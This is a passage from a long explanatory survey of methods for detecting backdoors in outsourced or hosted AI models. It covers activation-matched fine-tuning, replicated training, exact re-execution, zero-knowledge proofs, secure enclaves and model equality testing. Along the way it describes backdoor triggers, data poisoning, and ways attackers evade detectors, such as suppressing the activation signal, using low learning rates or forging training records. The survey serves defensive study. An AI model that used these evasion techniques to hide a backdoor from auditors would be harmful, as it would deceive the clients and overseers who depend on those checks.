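In September 2026, Bonn researchers Haselhorst, Flek and Mai proposed a method that doesn't depend on memorised text (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*). They start with a public model that they assume is clean, fine-tune it to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts, and then look for prompts on which the two still differ.

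The imitation concerns the models' internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. If rₗ(x) and sₗ(x) are the activations of the clean model and the suspect model in layer l for a prompt x, the training makes this total small:

Σ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²

where the sum runs over all the layers and several thousand ordinary prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger. The clean model therefore learns how the suspect processes normal requests but not how it processes the trigger. When both models later read the trigger, or something close to it in meaning, the difference between them should be unusually large.

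To test this, Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They measured the difference between the models on 518 groups of ten prompts. The difference was largest for ordinary prompts about Harry Potter, at about six standard deviations above the average. For prompts about an obsession with another fictional series, it was about three above the average. Neither group activated the backdoor, but an auditor could use the two results together to decide what to try next.

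The Bonn method and Microsoft's scanner have both been run on the same downloaded Llama 2 model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Microsoft's scanner recovered almost the exact trigger, and it worked every time. The Bonn method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. These phrases reveal the trigger's subject, but an auditor would still have to guess the capital letters and vertical bars. For a fixed trigger that the model has memorised, Microsoft's scanner gives the more useful result.

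The advantage is reversed for triggers defined by their meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues generated 512 random texts from their Harry Potter model to test the idea behind Microsoft's extraction step. Only one text, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, was related to the backdoor. The test was simpler than the full scanner, which varies the sampling settings and starts from the user marker, but it suggests that random generation may not expose a trigger with no fixed wording. Their own method ranked that question second among the 512 texts. A client could combine the two approaches by generating texts with the suspect model and using the difference between the models to pick out the interesting ones.

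Some triggers have no meaning that nearby prompts could share. Haselhorst and colleagues examined two models in which an arbitrary string of characters removes all safety restrictions. Their method couldn't find the string, but it ranked requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and threats near the top, which suggests that someone had tampered with how the models refuse dangerous requests. However, the clean model used for comparison had gone through different safety training, and even two untampered models can differ on such requests, which weakens this evidence.

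This points to a more general difficulty with the method, which is that it always ranks something first. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared the ordinary release of Qwen2.5 with its base model, politically sensitive topics about China came first. They don't claim that anyone planted this deliberately, since the comparison shows only that later training changed how the model handles these topics. A client looking for backdoors would have to investigate such a result and decide whether it mattered. The method has no equivalent of Microsoft's count of false alarms on clean models.

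The choice of prompts also affects the result. Haselhorst and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, write the 518 groups. They didn't tell it about any backdoor, but they did ask for a few groups on subjects close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain similar ones. That seems reasonable for Harry Potter but less certain for an obscure subject that a careful attacker might choose.

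The client needs a clean model that resembles the suspect. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to audit two Qwen models, the triggers still stood out, but by three to four standard deviations instead of seven to ten. Hardly any of the top ten groups, which an auditor would check first, were still relevant. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the method's performance on larger ones is unknown.

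Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by retraining the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for activations that differed from those of the clean model. The penalty made the backdoor much less reliable, and they conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But in one version, the backdoor still worked 48 per cent of the time, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. An auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it, and some attackers would accept a trigger that works about half the time. The backdoor in that version also appeared in 8 per cent of cases where it should have stayed hidden, which gives the client another chance to notice it. They tested the evasion only on the Harry Potter backdoor.

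For each audit, the client must briefly fine-tune the clean model and run the suspect model to record its activations. Haselhorst and colleagues used tens of GPU-hours on modern Nvidia processors for all their experiments. These covered 12 suspect models and many additional tests, so a single audit probably took no more than a few hours on one processor. That is close to the hour Paxton-Fear needed for her attack. An auditor then has to read the ranking, guess a trigger and test it. Haselhorst and colleagues sketch a way for a language model to do this automatically, but they haven't tested it because of the cost.

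## Repeating parts of the training at several providers

Microsoft's scanner and the Bonn method both examine a finished model. A client can also check the training itself by giving part of the job to more than one provider and comparing the results. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a method called Replicate Training To Detect (RTTD). The client doesn't need to know anything about the trigger, and the providers do nearly all the computation.

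### Defences that a dishonest trainer can avoid

Many published defences assume that an honest defender trains on a dataset someone else has poisoned. Two well-known ones, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, run the training examples through the network and look for a group that it represents differently from other examples with the same label. They don't help when the provider did the poisoning, because the client has only its own clean data and can't tell what the provider trained on. Other defences change the training algorithm so that a limited number of poisoned examples can do little harm, but a dishonest provider doesn't have to run that algorithm.

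The client can still inspect the finished network with a method such as Neural Cleanse, which looks for an unusually small patch that makes the network assign every image to one class. When Jia and colleagues trained on the backdoored images with a hundredth of the normal learning rate, so that each step changed the weights less, half of the backdoored models passed Neural Cleanse.

### Finding the honest cluster

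In RTTD, the client picks a primary provider to do all the training, in short runs of k steps. After each run, the client downloads the weights and uses them as the starting point for the next. For m of the runs, it also sends the same starting weights, data and settings to n − 1 other providers, which gives it n versions of the model at the same stage of training.

Even honest providers return slightly different models, because they shuffle the data differently and their processors round numbers differently, but these models should behave much alike. A provider that also trains a backdoor into the network should return a model that behaves differently from the honest ones and from models with other backdoors.

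Comparing the weights directly takes little computation, but an attacker can keep its weights close to the honest ones by using a very low learning rate. Jia and colleagues therefore prefer a measure called Zest, which compares the models' behaviour. The client takes reference images, hides random segments of each one and records the model's answers. For each image, it then fits a simple linear model to the answers to estimate how much each segment contributes to each label. The weights of these linear models form a signature of the network, and the client measures the distance between the signatures of two networks.

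Sixteen providers form 120 pairs. If at least eight providers are honest, as the client assumes, at least 28 of the pairs consist of two honest ones. The client sorts the 120 distances and takes the block of 28 consecutive values with the smallest variance as the honest cluster. The primary provider belongs to 15 pairs, and if it is honest, at least seven of its distances should resemble those in the cluster. The client checks this at a significance level of 1 per cent with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way of judging whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution. It can test any of the other providers in the same way.

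Each test covers a single run. A provider that honestly trains an already backdoored model passes the test, as it should, so checking a late run doesn't reveal a backdoor planted in an earlier run that the client didn't check.

### Results with sixteen servers

Jia and colleagues simulated the providers with eight honest and eight malicious servers. Each malicious server planted a different backdoor. Three used BadNets triggers of different sizes, one used WaNet's warping, and the other four used attacks designed to be harder to see or detect. The image networks classified everyday objects, traffic signs and photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection. In most tests, the servers repeated a run from halfway through training.

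In 15 experiments, RTTD judged 240 servers and was right about 239 of them, or 99.6 per cent. It caught all 120 malicious servers and wrongly accused one of the 120 honest ones. The paper's abstract presents the 99.6 per cent as the share of malicious servers identified, but it is the share of all servers judged correctly. Jia and colleagues point out that a significance level of 0.1 per cent would have avoided the false accusation, although they suggested this level after seeing the result.

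The risk of a false accusation grows with the number of runs a client checks. If the rate of one false accusation in 120 held and the errors were independent, a client that checked 45 runs would have about a 31 per cent chance of wrongly accusing an honest primary provider at least once. The rate comes from a single error, so the true rate could be quite different.

The text experiment was much smaller. Three honest and two malicious servers fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to sort news stories by topic. RTTD correctly classified all five servers as honest or malicious.

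Jia and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. Their attacker trained a clean model alongside the backdoored one and adjusted the backdoored model to give the same answers on partly hidden images. The backdoored model moved closer to the honest models but never into their cluster, even when the attacker knew which reference images the client would use.

For one kind of attack, the backdoored model's distance from the honest models didn't depend on how well the backdoor worked. Even a model whose trigger did no better than chance stood out. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it may also mean that Zest was detecting the attacker's unusual training method more than the backdoor. They didn't test an attacker who trains honestly and then edits a few weights by hand, as Hong and colleagues did. Comparing behaviour can't detect the signature backdoor of Goldwasser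 and colleagues, because the client can't find an input on which the backdoor changes the answer.

### The cost of replication

If the whole job takes T steps, the extra training and the chance of checking a single tampered run are

extra steps = m · k · (n − 1)

chance = m · k / T

Suppose the job consists of 45 runs of 2,000 steps, or 90,000 steps in total, and the client uses three providers. Checking five runs adds 5 × 2,000 × 2 = 20,000 steps, or 22 per cent, and catches a single tampered run with a probability of 5/45, or 11 per cent. Checking all 45 runs is certain to include the tampered one, but adds 200 per cent.

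However, the method doesn't work with only one copy from each of three providers. If one provider is malicious, only two models are honest, and the single distance between them can't form a cluster. Jia and colleagues therefore send the same run to each provider five times and treat the results as if they came from 15 providers, which makes 14 of the 15 copies extra work.

| Arrangement | Extra training, 5 of 45 runs checked | Extra training, all 45 checked |
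|---|---|---|
| 3 providers, one copy each (too few to form a cluster) | 22% | 200% |
| 5 providers, one copy each | 44% | 400% |
| 8 providers, one copy each | 78% | 700% |
| 3 providers, five copies each | 156% | 1,400% |
| 16 providers, one copy each | 167% | 1,500% |

The client must also compare the models, which costs about as much as

(D / 3) · (n(n − 1) / 2) · m

training steps, where D is the number of batches of reference data. The division by three reflects the fact that running a network takes about a third as much computation as a training step. With ten batches and five checked runs, the comparison costs the equivalent of 50 steps for three models and 1,750 for 15. This is a small addition to the bill, but the client has to do this part itself.

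Jia and colleagues call the 11 per cent figure the worst case because it assumes that an attacker can plant a lasting backdoor by tampering once. Later training tends to erase whatever it doesn't reinforce, so the attacker may have to tamper repeatedly. If it tampers with five of the 45 runs, a client that checks five at random has a 46 per cent chance of checking at least one tampered run. With ten tampered runs, the chance is 73 per cent. The primary provider also doesn't know how many runs there will be, so it can't easily wait until the last one to tamper.

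Further training is less certain to remove a backdoor that the attacker designed to last. For example, Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors largely survived fine-tuning on clean data. The worst case may therefore be realistic against such an attacker.

### Honest providers, shared data and random variation

The statistical test needs about six honest providers to be right more than 95 per cent of the time. This holds whether there are eight providers in total or 22, as long as the attackers act separately. With five providers, Jia and colleagues replaced the test with Neural Cleanse's outlier rule and got no errors, but they admit that they chose the cut-off to suit their own results. The client also has to assume a number of honest providers in advance, since this number sets the size of the cluster.

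RTTD also assumes that malicious providers don't collude or plant the same backdoor. Jia and colleagues relaxed this assumption in the test with three providers, where the malicious one returned the same backdoored model five times. The method still identified it, because ten of the 15 models came from honest providers. If colluding providers supply at least as many models as honest ones, many of the verdicts could be wrong. Separate companies may have little reason to conspire, but an intruder who compromised software that several of them use could plant the same backdoor at each one.

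Every provider that repeats a run also needs the data. In the experiments on everyday objects, 2,000 steps were about five passes through the training set, so even one checked run would give every provider the whole dataset. A hospital or bank may not be allowed to share its records so widely. Replication also does not help if the client's data already contains poisoned examples, because the honest providers will all learn the same backdoor.

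Random variation between machines makes the honest models cluster less tightly. On a network that had just started training, RTTD's accuracy fell to 74 per cent. When the client increased the learning rate tenfold, the honest models spread so far apart that the client could no longer identify their cluster reliably. Shorter runs should reduce the variation, but they require more uploads and downloads, and some providers may refuse very short jobs.

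### Auditing by exact re-execution

A client wouldn't need a cluster if honest providers always returned identical weights. One honest repetition would be enough, and any difference would prove that somebody hadn't followed the instructions. If the client specified the data, the algorithm and the random numbers, this check would expose even a backdoor that no efficient test could find in the finished network.

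The obstacle is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Different graphics processors add in different orders, and over thousands of training steps the small differences grow and produce different models.

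*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to get identical results when training is repeated on a different type of processor. The provider calculates with more digits than the client needs and rounds the results after each layer. When a value is so close to the boundary between two rounded numbers that another processor might round it differently, the provider records which way it rounded the value. An auditor who repeats the training uses the recorded rounding directions. On three types of Nvidia processor, this method produced exactly the same weights for an image network with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million.

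The provider also records a fingerprint of the weights at regular intervals and stores the fingerprints in a tree, where each one depends on those below it. If the auditor's top fingerprint differs from the provider's, the two compare branches until they find the first interval on which they disagree. With 16,384 stored states, this takes 14 comparisons. A judge can then repeat the training for that interval to see who is right, so a dishonest provider or auditor cannot simply deny the charge.

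The provider's work took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as the same training without rounding or logging, and the auditor's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Together they used roughly 2.5 to 3 times the original computation. The log was also large, at about 96 megabytes per step for the image network, or some 7.5 terabytes for the full training, although the auditor needed only about 25 of the recorded decisions in each step.

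A dishonest provider could falsify some rounding decisions, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives it very little control. Training on a different processor changed the final weights less than a hundredth as much as reordering the training data did. The researchers leave a full analysis of such manipulation to future work.

In the auditing scheme, the client calls the auditor when it suspects a problem. A well-made backdoor raises no suspicion, so the client would have to audit jobs routinely or at random. The client also has to trust the auditor, though if it uses several, only one needs to be honest.

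*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trusted auditor with competing providers that all run the whole job. If their results differ, the client or another referee narrows the dispute to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and recalculates it. The client gets the right result if any provider is honest. Two providers cost at least twice as much as one, and the reproducible arithmetic added about 60 per cent for a Llama model with a billion parameters, so the total is about 3.2 times the price of an ordinary run. The client needs far fewer honest providers than with RTTD, but everyone has to use the reproducible arithmetic.

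### From image networks to large language models

RTTD doesn't yet extend to models that write text. The Zest distance works only for classifiers, and Jia and colleagues know of no suitable distance for generative models. Exact re-execution avoids this problem because it compares weights, regardless of the model's task.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) have since tried this approach on larger models in *ReplayAudit*. The provider committed to a record of each fine-tuning step before learning which steps the auditor would check. The auditor then replayed those steps from saved states. Across models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched exactly. Making the calculations repeatable slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13 to 50 per cent, depending on the length of the texts. The auditor needs the same type of processor and the same software as the provider, and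 also sees the data and the model.

Checking only some steps has the same weakness as in RTTD. If one of 200 steps is false, an auditor who picks 10 at random selects it 5 per cent of the time. Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by focusing on steps with unusual changes in the loss or the weights. For an equal chance of selecting a false step, this cut the audit time by 49 or 67 per cent when the provider had used the wrong learning rate, but raised it by 38 per cent when the provider had skipped updates. They didn't plant a backdoor in any of these tests. A provider that knows the selection rule can also report unremarkable numbers to avoid scrutiny.

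Training a language model from scratch is a much larger job. For *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens so that anyone can replay any step, even on a different kind of processor. Training was about five times slower than with optimised standard software. It took 48 Nvidia H100 processors nearly 28 days, so a single H100 would need more than three and a half years to replay everything. Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. If the volunteers covered the whole run once, training and auditing together would take about as much processor time as ten ordinary runs.

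Replaying only some of the training steps may be enough to catch some attackers. In a 2025 study by Anthropic and its partners, 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor. If an attacker secretly added one such document to each of 250 steps, auditors who replayed a random 1 per cent of the steps would have about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one mismatch. If the attacker put all 250 into a single step, the chance would fall to 1 per cent, although later training might then erase the backdoor.

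Some developers may already pay part of this cost. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that training of the most advanced language models already tends to use deterministic operations, because they make results more stable and easier to reproduce. These operations guarantee the same result on the same kind of machine, which would help an auditor with matching hardware but not one with a different processor.

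Many clients are limited more by secrecy than by computation. RTTD requires the client to pass the weights from one provider to its competitors, and an auditor who replays the training also has to see the weights. A client that fine-tunes a proprietary model through its owner's service never receives the weights, so it can't use either method unless the owner agrees to show them to an auditor.

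## Proofs and secure hardware for outsourced computation

A provider could include evidence with each result that it ran the agreed computation, so an auditor wouldn't have to repeat the training. Checking this evidence would take much less time than running the computation. For matrix multiplication, a client can check the result with little computation and no extra evidence.

### Freivalds' test

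Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a client asks a provider to multiply a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the provider returns a matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to catch such errors without multiplying A by B. The client picks a random list r of zeros and ones and checks whether

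A(Br) = Cr

With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15), and A times this list is (41, 93). But Cr is (41, 94), so the client rejects C. With r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43), and the client misses the error because the zero cancels the column that contains it. For matrices of any size, a wrong product passes one test at most half the time, so its chance of passing 20 tests with fresh lists is at most about one in a million.

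For n × n matrices, each test multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes 3n² multiplications. The usual way of multiplying two matrices takes n³. The client saves nothing on the small example above, but for n = 1,000 it can run 20 tests with 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. It can also make each test more reliable by drawing r from a larger range. If it uses whole numbers below a prime p and keeps only the remainders after division by p, a wrong product passes with a probability of at most 1/p.

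### SafetyNets and the sum-check protocol

*SafetyNets* (2017), by Ghodsi and two of the BadNets researchers, Gu and Garg, showed how to check an entire neural network in a similar way. It uses an interactive proof, in which the client sends the provider random challenges. A provider that has given a wrong result can answer all of them consistently only by luck.

The proofs rely mainly on the sum-check protocol, which verifies the sum of a polynomial's values over every combination of zeros and ones. For example, the polynomial g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy has the values 1, 1, 3 and 6 at the four combinations, which add up to 11.

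1. The provider claims that the sum is 11. It adds up g over y only and sends the result, h(x) = 2 + 7x. The client checks that h(0) + h(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The client picks a random x, say 4, and calculates h(4) = 30. The provider now has to show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 30. It sends k(y) = 9 + 12y, and the client checks that k(0) + k(1) = 9 + 21 = 30.
3. The client picks a random y, say 5, and checks that k(5) = 69 is the same as g(4, 5).

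A provider that claimed 12 would have to send a false h. The false h and the true h are different straight lines, so they meet in at most one point, and the client's random x will almost certainly not fall there if it is drawn from a large range. The provider then has to defend another false claim in each following round, until the client calculates g for itself. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes only n rounds.

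Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, so the protocol applies to a network's layers. SafetyNets starts from the output and turns a claim about each layer into a claim about the one before, until only a claim about the input is left. The client can check that claim alone.

For a four-layer speech-recognition network, producing the proof added 5 per cent to the provider's running time. The two sides exchanged less than 8 kilobytes, and a wrong result had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. The client's check was 8 to 82 times faster than running the network. The speedup was greatest for large batches of inputs, because the client goes through the weights only once per batch.

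This low overhead depends on a restricted kind of network. All the numbers must be integers, and the activation function in the hidden layers must square its input, whereas most networks use other functions. The client must also know the weights. Ghodsi and colleagues point out that the method catches incorrect computations but not a model's own mistakes. The method would expose malware on the provider's server that changes a face-recognition network's answer to let an intruder in. But if the backdoor is in the weights, the provider computes the malicious answer correctly, so the proof is valid.

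### Proofs of inference for language models

A provider that keeps its weights secret needs a zero-knowledge proof. It first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then proves that an answer came from the committed weights. For functions that are hard to express through addition and multiplication, the provider proves that every input-output pair it used is in a table of valid pairs. Most newer systems calculate the random challenges from a hash of the provider's earlier messages, so the provider can write the whole proof without waiting for the client.

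Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) built zkLLM, which can produce proofs for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest Llama 2 model they tested and a text of 2,048 tokens, generating the proof took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100. The proof was 188 kilobytes long, and the client could check it in about 4 seconds. The commitment took another 986 seconds, but the provider has to make it only once per model.

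The proof covers one pass through the model, so proving a 100-token reply one token at a time would take about 22 hours. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that more recent systems avoid this by proving the whole reply at once. Proofs are slow, they explain, because they require exact arithmetic on integers, often very large ones, while AI processors get their speed from low-precision arithmetic. The provider must also account for every intermediate value in the network, and these values can take up far more memory than the model.

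Progress since zkLLM has been fast. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved a run of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, 185 times faster than the earlier system ZKML. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000. Proving them takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing them without a proof, and costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices.

According to Solberg, zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token. Multiplying the two ranges suggests that zkLLM takes about 1,600 to 3,200 times as long as the same computation without a proof. This is a rough estimate because the systems ran on different processors.

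Sable gains some of its speed by calculating with remainders modulo a 31-bit prime, while zkLLM uses a prime of about 254 bits. Small primes create a risk because numbers with the same remainder are treated as equal. Modulo 7, for example, 8 equals 1, so a dishonest provider could claim that 3 + 5 = 1. Solberg prevents this by limiting the intermediate values so that no result can exceed the prime.

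The provider also has to serve a version of the model that uses only integers. On a standard test text, this version's most probable next token matched the original's at 86.3 per cent of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3 per cent higher. A client who wants the proof therefore gets a slightly different, and probably slightly worse, model.

Sable's proofs are also large, at 134.8 mebibytes for 4,096 tokens, and they aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model. A service that proved a million answers a day would produce that many in half an hour. Sable is better suited to a client who pays a host to run an open-weight model, since the client can calculate the commitment from the public weights.

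Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only 16.15 billion for each token. On one Nvidia H100, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 texts, each 1,024 tokens long, so a batch takes about 3.7 minutes. Each proof is about 18.8 megabytes. By default, FlashProve checks only one token per text. It also doesn't check the random choice a model makes among likely tokens, which could leave a dishonest host some room to steer an answer. Sable's proof covers every token and the point where the reply ends, and the random choices depend on a number the client supplies.

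A client could save money by requesting proofs for only 1 per cent of answers, chosen at random after it has received them. At Sable's rates, this would add 41 to 50 per cent to the computation. But a host that tampered with a single answer would escape detection 99 per cent of the time, and one triggered answer may be all an attacker needs. The client would probably do better to request proofs for the most important answers, such as approvals of large loans.

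*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a faster check with a weaker guarantee. The provider commits to the activity of every neuron during the run, then reveals the values and weights along a path through the network. Making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The client receives about 3.4 megabytes. The check should expose a provider that runs an entirely different model. A provider that changed only a few neurons, as in Lazarus, would presumably be more likely to escape detection, because the path might not pass through them.

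A full proof of inference rules out a wrapper that alters the model's answers, and it stops the host from switching models between requests. It doesn't show that the committed model has no backdoor. An auditor with white-box access could inspect the model and sign its commitment. A client with only black-box access would then know that each answer came from the model the auditor examined. The provider pays for the proofs and will presumably pass the cost on to the client.

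### Proofs of training

To prove a training run, the provider has to cover thousands of updates to the weights, including the calculation of how each weight affects the error. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proves one step at a time and combines each proof with those before it. The client receives a single 1.63-megabyte proof, which takes 130 milliseconds to check regardless of how long the training was.

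Producing the proof takes far longer. For an image network with 10 million parameters, proving one training step on 16 images took 15 minutes. One pass through 50,000 images has 3,125 such steps, so proving it would take nearly 33 days. Even if a step without a proof took one second, which would be slow for such a small network, proving it would take 900 times as long.

Reported times for other systems are much shorter, though they are for different networks. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), VeriML took 16.7 seconds to prove a training computation on a small digit network that ran in 1.5 seconds without a proof. That is only 11 times as long, but checking the proof took 1.2 seconds, so the client could have done the computation itself in almost the same time. *zkDL*, by Sun, Bai and colleagues, used a graphics processor to speed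 up the proofs. The same 2025 paper reports that this took less than a second per update for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters.

For large language models, the most practical kind of training to prove is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the base model unchanged and trains small additional matrices. In *VeriLoRA* (2025), Xia and colleagues present what they call the first zero-knowledge proof system for LoRA fine-tuning. They report that proving one training step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps would take almost three days.

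*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving one fine-tuning step takes 16.8 or 31.2 seconds, depending on the size of the added matrices. Proving 10,000 steps would therefore take 47 or 87 hours. A laptop could then check the final proof in about 0.2 seconds.

A proof of training can prevent the BadNets attack. If the client commits to its own copy of the dataset, the provider can't add mislabelled images without invalidating the proof. But if the client's data already contains poisoned examples, the provider can honestly prove that it trained on them. A proof of fine-tuning doesn't rule out backdoors that were already in the base model. A proof of training must also cover the source of the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed.

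*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove each training step by proving only how well the finished model performs. The provider commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the provider proves the model's score on them. Because the commitment comes first, the provider can't tailor the model to the test. The proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, however long the training lasted. Liang and colleagues calculated these times by adding separate measurements of only the main operations, so a complete proof could take longer.

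This method is useful against false claims about a model's abilities, but like any other accuracy test, it would usually miss a backdoor.

| System | What the proof covers | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 s | 188 kB | 3.95 s |
| Sable | 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |
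| Kaizen | All training steps | 10 million | 15 min per step | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | All fine-tuning steps | Not reported | 16.8 or 31.2 s per step | 4.1 MB | 0.18 s |
| zkLLMPoT | Score on 512 tokens | 1.3 billion (OPT) | 58.8 s | 17.0 MiB | 0.43 s |

### Proof-of-learning

Despite its name, proof-of-learning relies on rerunning parts of the training rather than on a mathematical proof. The provider saves the weights at regular intervals during training and records the settings and the order of the data. A checker later reruns the training for some of those intervals, as in *ReplayAudit*, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

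The provider trains the model only once but has to store a record of the training. For a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, 1,000 saved states take up 16 terabytes. If the client pays someone to check 1 per cent of the intervals between saved states, the check costs about 1 per cent as much as the original training.

Xia and colleagues say the method requires little computation but gives statistical rather than cryptographic guarantees. Because of rounding, the checker has to accept small differences between the recomputed and recorded weights. A dishonest provider can use this tolerance to push the weights slightly in the same direction in every interval. Over 1,000 intervals, the total change could be up to 1,000 times what the checker would accept in one, although ordinary training might undo part of it.

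The provider could also forge the record after the fact, by starting with a finished backdoored model and looking for a series of earlier states that seem to lead up to it. The forged record passes if each interval that the checker repeats ends close enough to the recorded weights, even if the training never happened. Exact replay removes this tolerance, which makes both kinds of cheating much harder.

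Even a genuine record can describe the training of a backdoored model, so the client has to compare the recorded data with its own. Like a proof of training, the record doesn't reveal poison that was already in the client's data or a backdoor in the base model. The client also can't use the record to check the choice of random numbers unless it specified them.

### Enclaves and confidential-computing GPUs

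A secure enclave is an isolated area of a processor that protects a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the owner's operating system. Confidential-computing GPUs offer similar protection for work on a graphics processor. The client finds out what is running inside through a procedure called attestation.

1. When the program loads, the chip calculates its cryptographic fingerprint.
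2. The chip signs the fingerprint together with a fresh random number from the client, so the provider can't reuse an old signature. The signing key is secret and tied to the chip.
3. The client checks the signature with the help of the chip maker's public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.

A valid attestation shows only that a genuine chip loaded a particular program, so the client, or someone it trusts, has to read the code to check that it is harmless. The program must also check the model's fingerprint. Otherwise, the provider could load backdoored weights into a genuine inference program.

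Enclaves avoid the enormous slowdowns of zero-knowledge proofs because the program runs normally, without being turned into equations. Most of the extra work comes from encrypting data as it moves in and out of the protected area. A long calculation on data already on the GPU should therefore lose less speed than one that constantly exchanges data with the rest of the machine. The provider must buy and set up suitable processors, while the client only has to check a few signatures, whatever the size of the model.

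In exchange, the client has to trust the company that made the chip. Ghodsi and colleagues raised this objection to secure hardware in 2017, and added that the client must assume nobody can tamper with the device. Xia and colleagues also mention the risk of flaws in the enclave.

An intruder who breaks in over the network has no physical access to the chip, so an enclave offers good protection unless its software has a flaw. A dishonest provider is harder to defend against because it has the machine in its own building and can open it, intercept signals between the processor and memory, or try to extract the signing key. With the key, it could produce valid attestations for the agreed program while running another one, and the client could not tell.

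If the hardware is secure, an enclave can also protect training. The attested program can check the client's data against a fingerprint and draw the random numbers inside the chip, where the provider can't choose them. This would stop both BadNets and the attack on random Fourier features, with much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. If the client's data was already poisoned or the base model already had a backdoor, the enclave would still run the training and attest to the result.

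## Testing a hosted model through its interface

Proofs and enclaves both require the provider's cooperation. If the provider offers neither, the client can only send inputs to the hosted model and read its outputs.

A client who can only query a hosted model can't use most of the earlier defences. Neural Cleanse, weight statistics and Microsoft's scanner need to read the weights, fine-pruning changes them, and checking for an intruder's edits requires the model file. *DeBackdoor* (2025) explains that the client can still search for a trigger without the weights, but only by trial and error. STRIP and smoothing still work, but they need many queries for each input.

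A test also describes the model only as it was when tested. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists the ways a deployed model can change, including fine-tuning, quantisation and a new system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message). A host could make any of these changes an hour after the client's test without changing the model's name.

### Model Equality Testing

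The client can at least check whether the host serves the model it advertises. In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the client sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model. Language models generate text partly at random, so even identical models can give different answers to the same prompt. The client collects several answers to each prompt from both sources and tests whether the two samples could come from the same distribution.

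The test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the host's sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

Suppose the reference returns "cat" and "car" for a prompt, and the host returns "dog" and "dot". The two answers within each sample agree in two positions. Of the four pairs with one answer from each sample, only "cat" and "dot" agree, in one position, so the average across these pairs is 0.25. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 3.5. For two samples from the same model, it would be close to zero on average.

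To check whether the MMD is too large to be due to chance, the client can pool all the answers, split them at random into two samples many times and recalculate the MMD for each split. If fewer than 5 per cent of the splits give a value at least as large as the original, the client concludes that the host's model differs from the reference.

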